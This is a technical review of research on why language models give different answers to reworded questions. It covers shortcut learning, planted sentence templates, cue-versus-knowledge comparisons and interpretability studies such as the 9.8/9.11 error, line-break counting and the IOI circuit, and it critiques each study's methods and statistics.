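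D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data themselves favour a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous, and a network trained on such photographs relied heavily on the ink. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use them, and every well-trained copy of the network should share the fault. When the problem is underspecification, a sound rule is just as accurate as a shortcut, and arbitrary details of the training run decide which one the network learns, so identically trained copies should fail in different ways.

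In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT (trained the existing model further) 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the random choices in training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions. The researchers also tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. In MNLI, a sentence that shares most of its words with another often does follow from it, so a model that only compares words will answer yes. The copies' accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others behaved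 much like bag-of-words models, which ignore word order.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with five versions of a larger BERT, each pretrained from a different random start and then fine-tuned 20 times. Both pretraining and fine-tuning affected how much a copy relied on shortcuts. The rank correlation between accuracy on ordinary questions and accuracy on HANS, the test set that includes the swapped pairs, was 0.07, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would barely have helped to find one that had learned a better rule. The correlation was about 0.4 for misspelt questions, so ordinary accuracy does predict some kinds of robustness.

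The argument also applies to other trained systems, such as probes. A probe trained to detect true statements may learn the phrasing of its training sentences and fail on reworded ones. A learned rule can also involve more than one cue. For example, models can do arithmetic by combining many rough rules.

### What makes a rule easy or frequent

Geirhos and colleagues say that how easy a rule is to learn depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method, all of which a researcher can change. This keeps the claim that training prefers easy rules from being circular, as it would be if "easy" only meant "the one the network learned". The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit, so it could easily use position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken that shortcut.

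The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The size of the gradient on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. If a simple cue raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks to a fiftieth of its former size, which leaves little pressure to learn anything else about the example.

Frequency matters because training minimises average loss. Suppose 1% of the maths problems about prices in a training set use the form "5 dollars" and the rest use "$5". A rule that fails on every "5 dollars" problem loses at most one percentage point of accuracy on these problems. A model could therefore fail on a form that appears in training but is rare in that kind of problem, which would explain how it could fail on "5 dollars" in a maths question even though the phrase is common in web text. This is a hypothesis, because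 nobody has published the relevant counts for the models that failed.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts frequency into a formula. Let c(k) be the number of times a candidate answer k appears in the training text, and c(t, k) the number of times it appears with task t. Then

P(k) = c(k) / Σ c(k′), P(t | k) = c(t, k) / Σ c(t′, k)

where the sums run over all candidates and all tasks. A prompt offers two candidates, and its content supports one of them. The other is the shortcut if it and its usual task occur together more often in training. For example, a question about Australia's capital might mention both Sydney and Canberra. If text about Australian cities features Sydney far more often, frequency will favour the wrong one. The formula predicts which way errors should lean, but the counts are only a stand-in for what a model has learned.

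### A test with planted sentence patterns

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model will use grammar as a shortcut. They took facts from Wikipedia as pairs, such as Catalonia and its country, Spain. They gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague so that words like "located" would not give away the subject. A sentence about a country, for example, said only that the two things had "a fundamental association".

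The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples, then asked the models to complete each pair under five settings. They also tested each pair with a template from another domain (subject area). The table shows accuracy for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already learned to follow instructions, first with the pair's usual template and then with one from another domain.

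| Setting | Example of the usual template, to be completed with "Spain" | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | Catalonia is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | Catalonia is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
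| Disfluent | Catalonia operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Catalonia and | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Shaib and colleagues report a drop of roughly 0.40 to 0.60 when a prompt uses another domain's template. When models without instruction training are included, the individual drops in the exact, synonym and antonym settings range from 0.37 to 0.57. The models' errors often matched the new template. When the sentence about Catalonia used the template for what kind of thing something is, the 7B model answered "province". A model that had only memorised that Catalonia goes with Spain would have answered "Spain" under any template.

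High accuracy on the antonym sentences is a warning sign because they no longer express the claim the model learned to complete. A model that relied on meaning should have become less likely to answer "Spain", but accuracy barely changed. The example in the table is a poor opposite, since lacking a detachment is close to having an association. Other antonym sentences are clearer, such as one in which the two things rarely connect.

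However, grammar alone was not enough, because accuracy was at most 0.28 on the disfluent sentences even though they keep the same sequence of parts of speech. In the examples above, the exact, synonym and antonym sentences also share small words such as "is", "to" and "a", most of which the disfluent sentence replaces. The models may therefore have learned a pattern of common words as much as a grammatical template.

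The paraphrase row is closest to the brittleness in the previous section, because paraphrasing changes a sentence's structure but keeps its meaning and subject. Compared with the exact wording, accuracy fell by 0.40 for the 1B model, 0.17 for the 7B and 0.10 for the 13B. Larger models lost much less accuracy on paraphrases, but size did not help when the wording came from another domain's template.

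The vague sentences also weaken the case that the models made a mistake, since "Catalonia has a fundamental association with" could reasonably end in "Barcelona". During fine-tuning, only the template indicated which fact to supply, so using it was a sensible way to fit the data. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn such a cue and rely on it more than on the words, but weaker evidence that they would do so when the words make the question clear.

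### Do models trained by others show the same pattern?

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used two tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers. One task was to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. FlanV2 has a fixed set of templates for wording each task. The researchers didn't know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they sorted the combinations by performance. They counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered the example correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly.

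Shaib and colleagues then replaced words with synonyms. On the tweets, accuracy was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o, and 1.00 and 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-4-Maverick had no gap on the tweets and a gap of only 0.03 on the sentence pairs, which they interpret as memorisation.

The sorting itself must produce part of these gaps. A model whose answers don't depend on grammar, but which struggles with one confusingly worded template, will fail on the original and probably on the synonym version too, and the method will record this as a cross-domain drop. The researchers also left out examples that a model got right with every template, which show no sign of the effect. The samples also look small. GPT-4o-mini's accuracies on tweets are all multiples of 1/8 in-domain and 1/9 cross-domain, as they would be if each were based on only a few answers.

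When GPT-4o-mini was given a tweet about making art and playing a computer game and asked what the tweet's attitude was *not*, it replied that the attitude was positive, as if the "not" were missing. But Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks. They did not test reasoning models.

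### Models that know the numbers but follow other cues

A model may also use a surface cue when it has the knowledge to do without one. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare pairs of items on ten numerical attributes, including river length, mountain height and atomic number. Each attribute had up to 1,000 items. Every pair appeared in 12 prompts, with three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. The researchers separately asked the models for the numbers themselves.

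Ranking the items by the numbers a model gave for them was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare them. The smallest models barely beat chance on the comparisons. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared items less accurately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their comparison errors. The method somewhat overstates the accuracy of the numbers. Models sometimes mentioned a year before the answer, so when a reply contained several numbers, the software took the one closest to the truth.

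Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues: which name came first, which item was more popular (judged by page views), and which name was closer in typical usage to words like "longest". Popularity is a fairly good guide, since the more popular item was the larger one more than half the time for eight of the ten attributes. The figure was 68% for countries but only 24% for chemical elements, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are better known.

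A model that knows the facts will often agree with such cues by coincidence. The researchers therefore built a subset in which each cue, and the model's own numbers, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time and independently of one another. For each cue they calculated a risk ratio:

RR = P(correct | cue points to the right answer) / P(correct | cue points to the wrong answer)

Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as accurate when the larger item was in the model's preferred position as when it wasn't, a ratio of about 2. Order had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model, and in most small and medium-sized models it mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Swapping two names doesn't change the meaning, so the order effect also directly measures brittleness.

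The researchers next trained a simple statistical model to predict each language model's choices from the three cues alone. Its average accuracy ranged from 59% to 70%. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did, but the larger models' own numbers usually predicted their choices better.

Larger models also relied on their numbers more when the numbers were further apart. Lehmann and colleagues compared answers that followed the numbers but went against the cues with answers that followed the cues but went against the numbers. The gap between a model's two numbers was larger in the first group, by 0.04 standard deviations for a 1B model and 0.79 for a 32B model. They describe this as a strategic choice between knowledge and shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that the numbers and the cues always both contribute to each answer's score, and a large difference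 in the numbers outweighs the cues. They studied only the models' outputs, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. It also made the effect of all three cues negligible in the two larger models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but order still mattered a lot in the 1.7B model. In some cases the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it, instead of calculating the answer.

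### How much everyday brittleness does this explain?

The planted correlation in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* was unusually strong, with one template for each kind of fact. Ordinary training text is messier, but it also contains strong correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examined a dataset in which people had written sentences that followed from, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. Every sentence containing "nobody is" was a contradiction, probably because negating the original was the quickest way to write one. Such patterns are hard to design out of a dataset. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of questions about cause and effect, paired its questions so that a model relying on similar content would answer wrongly. It found that models might still exploit patterns of phrasing, so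 it added a second set of wordings.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tests more directly whether a correlation in training data causes a behaviour. It uses Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published the data they used to teach it to answer questions. The model tends to add "i hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part maths problems, and the phrase appears with such problems in that data. When the researchers trained on the same examples with the phrase removed, the model never used it. Changing the proportion of examples that contained the phrase also changed how often the model used it. This is strong evidence that frequency in real data can tie a behaviour to the form of a question, though the behaviour here is a harmless phrase rather than a wrong answer.

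A simple account based on frequency doesn't explain some results in the previous section. Sclar and colleagues found that a good format for one model was often a poor one for another. If common formats worked best because models had seen them more often, the same formats should tend to win across models, since their training text probably overlaps heavily. Underspecification explains this result more easily, because it allows arbitrary details of training to determine which cue a model depends on. Frequency also doesn't easily explain why new names in maths problems changed individual answers but left average accuracy almost unchanged, as Mirzadeh and colleagues found. Nor does word frequency obviously explain the strong effect of order in the entity comparisons.

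To measure how much brittleness comes from training correlations, researchers would need a model with open training data and a set of questions that it gets wrong only after rewording. They could count how often each wording occurs with that kind of question, retrain the model on data that balances the wordings, and see how many of the errors disappear. The Tülu 3 experiment did this for a stock phrase, but none of these studies has done it for the changes in answers that benchmarks record.

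## Where inside the model does a reworded question go wrong?

A more direct way to look for the cause of a flip is to run the original question and the reworded one through the same model and compare the activations. Han and colleagues did this with their edited maths problems. Of the 677 pairs, 341 differ in the characters' names and 336 in the format of the numbers, as when "60%" becomes "60 percent". The flip rates of the three instruction-trained models were:

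| Model | All pairs | New names | Reformatted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

### What the flip rates can show

Han and colleagues ran each prompt only once, always taking the most likely token, so their figures don't separate the effect of the wording from noise. But noise can't explain all of the flips. Suppose an edit did nothing except give the model a second attempt, with the same chance p of solving the problem. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one would be

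p(1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. All three rates for reformatted numbers are well above that, so these edits must have made the problems harder to solve or the answers harder to score. For Mistral the effect was very large. A flip requires a correct answer to the original, so the model must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in that group. At most 36.9% of the pairs could then have changed from wrong to right, which means that measured accuracy fell by at least 26 percentage points.

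The rates for new names are near or below the 25% limit. A new name may do little more than give the model another attempt at problems it only sometimes solves. That would fit the stable averages in *GSM-Symbolic*.

A fall of at least 26 points is surprisingly large for an edit like "5 dollars", and the scoring program may have caused some of it. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs. A model that has just read "5 dollars" may be more likely to write "18 dollars" there, and the program could mark this wrong if it accepts only "18". Added units can't explain the flips on names, though. The main text of the paper gives neither the models' accuracy on the original questions nor the rule for matching answers. Rescoring the saved answers by their numerical value would show how much of the fall came from scoring. This matters for the internal results too, because a flip due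 to scoring would lead researchers to the place where the model produced "dollars", not to a mistake in the sum.

### Where the two runs diverge

Han and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the two versions of a problem diverged at an earlier layer when the model's answer flipped. In Mistral, the top-scoring tokens first differed at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. The averages were 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama-3, which has 32 layers like Mistral, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen, which has 28.

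These differences are statistically significant but are weak predictors for any one problem. Given one flipped and one unflipped pair chosen at random, guessing that the pair with the earlier divergence had flipped would be right about 58% of the time for Mistral, 54% for Llama-3 and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

A second measure tracks what happens after the runs diverge. Let Δ_l be the difference between the two runs' predicted probabilities at layer l (Han and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical). The Cascading Amplification Index is the share of the later layers at which this gap grows:

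CAI = Σ 1[Δ_{l+1} > Δ_l] / (L − l₀)

The sum runs from the first diverging layer, l₀, to the second-to-last layer. L is the number of layers, and the bracket equals 1 when the gap grows and 0 otherwise. The index averaged 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for unflipped pairs in Mistral, 0.548 and 0.511 in Llama-3, and 0.500 and 0.472 in Qwen. In Qwen's flipped pairs, the gap grew at only half of the later layers on average, too few to call a cascade. The index also ignores the size of each change, so nine tiny increases and one collapse would score 0.9.

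In Mistral, the average gap for flipped pairs was about 1.7 times the gap for stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the final layer. Some of that growth follows from the definition of a flip, since the model gives two different answers to a flipped pair and usually gives the same answer to both questions in a stable pair.

These measurements also come from the position of the answer. If the model has written out its working by then, a mistake in an intermediate sum would be enough to make the two runs diverge there. The results therefore don't show that the model misread the question, because even the early layers at that position can be processing a late step in the solution.

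### Patching, ablation and three types of failure

To test what causes the flips, Han and colleagues took the first 60 from each model. They reran the reworded question and, one layer at a time, swapped in vectors from the successful run on the original question at the positions where the two versions diverge. They counted a flip as recovered if the model then answered correctly. This patching recovered 43 of the 60 flips in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. Han and colleagues infer that errors pass through a bottleneck in Llama-3 but spread along many routes in the other two models.

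Qwen's result of zero is questionable. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only in the vectors of the changed tokens. If the prompts line up token by token, swapping those vectors turns the edited prompt back into the original, and the model has to give its original answer. A swap after the first layer or two should often work almost as well, because the change has had little chance to affect the other tokens' vectors. But "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens, as can two names, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers aligned such prompts. Models also split text differently, so misaligned swaps could have reduced recovery more in one model than in another.

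They also zeroed the output of one layer's attention or MLP at a time, and counted a flip as rescued if any single ablation produced the right answer. Zeroing attention rescued 27 of Mistral's 60 flips, and zeroing an MLP rescued 21. In Qwen, zeroing attention rescued 24 and zeroing an MLP rescued 29. In Llama-3, zeroing an MLP rescued 46.

These counts are hard to interpret without a baseline. A 32-layer model gets 64 attempts at each problem, and deleting a whole component is a large disturbance that might change an uncertain answer in either direction. Running the same ablations on problems the model got wrong in both versions would show how often a wrong answer becomes correct by chance.

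Han and colleagues use these results to sort failures into three types. They call failures localized if patching recovers more than half of them, as in Llama-3. If patching recovers fewer than a tenth, they call the failures distributed when attention ablations rescue more cases than MLP ablations (Mistral), and entangled when MLP ablations rescue more (Qwen). These last two labels depend on gaps of six and five cases out of 60, which another sample could easily reverse.

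The paper describes the contrast as an architectural divide, but it covers only one model of each type. The three models also differ in their training data, their tokens and the way their developers taught them to follow instructions. Even models with the same architecture can behave differently, as McCoy and colleagues found with 100 versions of BERT. To show that architecture is responsible, researchers would need several models of each design, preferably trained on the same data.

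As a test of the three types, Han and colleagues tried to repair the flips. One method fine-tuned a few layers, rewarding correct answers and pulling the activations on the edited problem towards those on the original. The other was steering. The number of flips that came right was:

| Model | Fine-tuning chosen layers | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25 of 222 (11.3%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
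| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 305 (4.9%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |

A third method, which makes a small targeted edit to an MLP's weights, left Qwen slightly worse off and mostly produced malformed answers.

Llama-3 was the easiest to repair, as its localized failures would suggest. However, its five-point lead over Qwen under steering has a standard error of about three points. Han and colleagues also don't report how many flips a random vector of the same size would have fixed, or how many correct answers the repairs made wrong. The 43 patching recoveries used activations from a successful run on the same problem, so patching only works for someone who already has a wording that the model answers correctly. Steering, which uses one average direction for every problem, left nearly nine in ten of Llama-3's flips in place.

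### 9.8 and 9.11

Many language models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) describes how the research organisation Transluce investigated this error in 2024 using Monitor, its tool for inspecting and adjusting the neurons (single units inside MLP layers) of Llama-3.1-8B. Transluce mainly suspected neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.8, so these associations could have contributed to the error. Turning these neurons down reduced the error rate by 21%. This intervention shows that the neurons contributed to the error, but if 21% is a relative reduction, about four fifths of the errors remained.

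Sandoval also cites experiments by Levy and Geva (2025) suggesting that models store a number as a string of digits rather than as a quantity. This could explain why a model might compare 11 with 8, but not why the mistake would depend on the layout of the prompt.

Sandoval reports this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked to compare decimals, the model was wrong every time if the question followed "Q:" and a new line began with "A:", and wrong 95% of the time in its own chat format. It was right every time when the word "Answer:" came straight after the question. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, but at temperature zero these runs mostly repeat one computation. The paper's confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore measures how consistently the software repeats a result and doesn't show how reliably the model compares decimals. An appendix also lists a one-line version of the "Q:" and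 "A:" prompt as the format that always works, so either removing a line break reverses the answer or one of the descriptions is mistaken.

Sandoval first looked for the place where the formats diverge. At layer 25 of 32, the logit lens's top token was "9" in the working format and "both" in the failing one. Sandoval interprets the "9" as a commitment to the correct answer, but "9.11" also starts with "9", so the token is consistent with either answer.

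Format tokens, such as headers and markers, also accounted for more of layer 10's attention output in the failing format (75.6%) than in the working one (59.4%). This larger share was not crowding out the numbers or otherwise causing the error, which persisted when Sandoval set the share to values between 40% and 60%.

Copying all of a layer's activations from the working format into the failing one produced gibberish. Sandoval takes this as a sign that the two formats use incompatible representations. A simpler explanation is that the prompts have different lengths and the code matched positions by number, so it would often have copied one word's activations onto a different word.

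Copying only the layer 10 attention from the working format into the failing one gave the right answer, but copying the attention in layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying the layer 10 attention from the failing format into the working one made the model answer wrongly. An intervention that works in both directions is normally strong evidence of a cause.

The evidence here is much narrower than the paper claims. Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers, and the model made the error on only two of them in the failing format. The transplant fixed 9.8 versus 9.11 but failed on 10.9 versus 10.11. Sandoval reports success on four of the five pairs, apparently counting the three that the model had not got wrong.

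The paper's most striking claim is that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough to fix the error, while any 7 are too few and the odd-numbered heads never help. There are good reasons to doubt this:

- Head numbers are only labels, and nothing in a transformer gives even-numbered heads a role of their own. If half of the 32 heads did this job, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about 1 in 600 million. A fault in the test seems likelier.
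- Sandoval describes trying every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That is about 6.6 million runs, yet the paper puts the total computing time at four to five hours on an A100 graphics processor, handling one prompt at a time. It would have needed to complete more than 360 runs a second, which is far beyond such hardware with a model of this size.
- The explanation for the threshold doesn't work. According to Sandoval, the model needs five particular features to be active, and each even head contributes to two or three of them. But choosing one head for each feature would cover all five with at most five heads, so some groups of seven should succeed.

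The layout plausibly affected the answer, and anyone with the model can check this. The claim that attention in layer 10 causes the error needs independent replication, ideally with many pairs of numbers and with prompts that line up token by token.

### Characters that disrupt a count

A better-understood failure involves line breaks. Much training text, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. To continue it correctly, a model must predict a line break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

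In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to calculate these lengths.

Early layers estimate how many characters the line already contains. As the count rises from 1 to 150, the average vector moves along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without the enormous values that long lines would need if the model stored the count as one growing number.

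Other attention heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. A head multiplies a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier token, and attends more to tokens that give a larger product. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "boundary heads" for heads whose product is large when the current count is slightly below the width recorded at the previous line break. These heads therefore attend to that line break as the current line nears its edge. Several of them respond at different distances from the edge, and together they estimate how many characters remain. Later features compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word.

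Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the count inside the model while leaving the text alone. If a is the activation, μ_42 the average activation at a count of 42, and μ_c the average at some other count c, the patched value is

a − μ_42 + μ_c

Making this change in three early layers, at the last two tokens and within the six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Altering the estimate of characters remaining also changed the prediction. Deleting the six-dimensional count greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. This is strong evidence that the count causes the line break, because the intervention changes one specific quantity and has the expected effect.

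The heads that build the count use the previous line break as their reference, which is a weak point in the mechanism. Each head attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over more recent ones. Its output indicates a short line of roughly four characters per token while it attends to the line break, and a longer line after it stops. Anything else that attracts the head's attention can therefore distort the count.

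Gurnee and colleagues exploited this with "visual illusions", strings of characters that draw the attention of particular heads and disrupt the model's tracking of position. One is "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage in diff files, the files programmers use to list changes between two versions of a document. A head that learned to use "@@" as a reference point in those files would give the wrong position when the string appeared in ordinary prose. If this explains the failure, it resembles the shortcuts in the previous section.

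Inserting "@@" adds two characters, which also moves the correct place for a line break, so a fair test has to keep the line the same length. Since the experimenter changes the text directly, any resulting change in the prediction is an effect of the inserted string. It is harder to show that the string causes the error by distracting the attention heads, because it also changes many other activations. The most direct test would leave "@@" in place, restore the heads' original attention, and check whether the model predicts the line break again.

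This case has the most complete chain from input to error of those covered here, but it comes from a single model whose weights are not public. The model is also very good at the skill involved, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest may be why the mechanism was so clear. Some of their early attempts with patching and probes made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compared open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

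### One extra word

Rude or polite wording can also change an answer. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting, with three grades of insult. They tested seven models and limited each reply to one token.

The strongest insults lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.6%, Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 59.1% to 46.9% and GPT-5-nano's from 64.7% to 62.0%. Random words lowered accuracy about as much, to 15.7%, 45.9% and 60.3%. Any stray word seems to disrupt these models, so the results are weak evidence that tone itself has an effect. But accuracy fell steadily from mild to severe insults in four of the seven models.

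The one-token limit probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy, because it penalises replies in full sentences. The next-token scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised does the same. When Shimgekar and colleagues allowed free-form answers, 31 of the 35 changes in accuracy were not statistically significant, and Gemini's accuracy with the strongest insults fell only from 79.4% to 77.5%.

To look for a cause, Shimgekar and colleagues traced Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with attribution graphs. This method replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer's output using features, and then estimates how much each feature contributed to the answer. They sorted the features by how much their activation varied across the versions of a question, calling the most stable quarter "core" features and the most variable quarter "variant" features.

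On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the strongest insults raised the average activation of variant features by 163% and lowered that of core features by 39%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words may divert computation away from stable reasoning. But the way they chose the groups makes a rise in the variant features almost inevitable. A feature that responds to "banana" is inactive on the original question and becomes active when someone adds the word, so it varies enough to count as variant, and its activation rises. In Gemma, the same feature, which responded to "banana" and "monkey", was the most active one for "banana" on a biology question, a maths problem and a calendar puzzle.

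The features' estimated influence on the answer is more informative, because it wasn't used to sort them. On ARC-Easy, the influence of variant features rose by 70% with the strongest insults, though this was only 0.07 standard deviations. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, random words reduced the accuracy of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, yet the influence of variant features across the traced models fell by 19%, a change that was not statistically significant. A strong response to an extra word is not enough to make a model fail. In Qwen3-1.7B, a feature for "banana" responded strongly on the biology question, but random words barely changed the model's overall accuracy, which was 28.3% with them and 28.0% without.

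Shimgekar and colleagues did not intervene on any of these features, so they have shown only a correlation. A direct test would be to suppress the "banana" feature while leaving the word in the prompt, and check whether this restores the lost answers more often than suppressing a random feature of similar strength.

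## What happens to a known circuit when its prompt format changes?

The experiments in the last section looked inside the model for the cause of a wrong answer. Researchers can also start from a circuit they already understand, change the prompt, and check whether the circuit still matches the model's behavior. The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object.

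Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. The model is old and tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters in 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. This measure is lenient because "Mary" only has to score higher than "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%, probably because there the right name has to score higher than every other word.

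### A three-step algorithm and its heads

According to Wang and colleagues, a simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They found 26 heads, of seven types, that carry it out:

| Type of head | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
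| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first one |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John" and send a signal to avoid John |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to a name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
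| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal one head sends to a later component with the signal it sends on a prompt about three unrelated people, then measured how far the logit difference fell.

The signal from the S-inhibition heads has two parts. One identifies the repeated name, and the other marks where that name first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts in which one or both parts pointed to the wrong person. The resulting logit difference was roughly

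2.31 × s_pos + 0.99 × s_name

where s_pos is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and s_name is 1, 0 or −1 for the correct, an unrelated or the reversed name. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. With both parts reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". Changing the output of just four heads reversed the answer, which is strong evidence that the model depends on this signal for prompts of this kind.

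To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues set the heads outside it to their average values over the three-person prompts. No name repeats in those prompts, so the averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name to avoid. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. The MLP layers stayed on during this test, and the model can't do the task when every MLP layer except the first is off.

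The circuit was also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, their preferences for the right name differed by 3.09, which is most of the full model's normal preference. The model probably has routes to the answer that the circuit leaves out.

### Repeating the other name

The algorithm relies on John being the only person whose name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the gift. The correct answer was still "Mary", but GPT-2 small preferred "John" on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model preferred "John" on only 0.4% of prompts, so the errors came from repeating Mary's name and not from the extra text.

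Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench".

The algorithm should fail on both DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. On a DoubleIO prompt, step 1 produces John, Mary, Mary, John. Both names appear more than once, so step 2 discards both and step 3 has nothing to output. On a TripleIO prompt, the list is John, Mary, Mary, Mary, John, and step 2 again discards both names. Nainani and colleagues expected the circuit to suppress the most frequent name and answer "John", but that would require counting repetitions, which the original algorithm doesn't do. Under either reading, the answer should not be "Mary".

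With 200 prompts of each kind, the average logit differences were:

| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness in this table is the circuit's value divided by the model's, without the earlier formula's correction for an empty model. The circuit did well on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve, and it outperformed the full model on them. This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to use the circuit to explain brittleness, because the two extra sentences in TripleIO cut the model's preference for the right name by almost two thirds and the circuit reproduced none of that loss.

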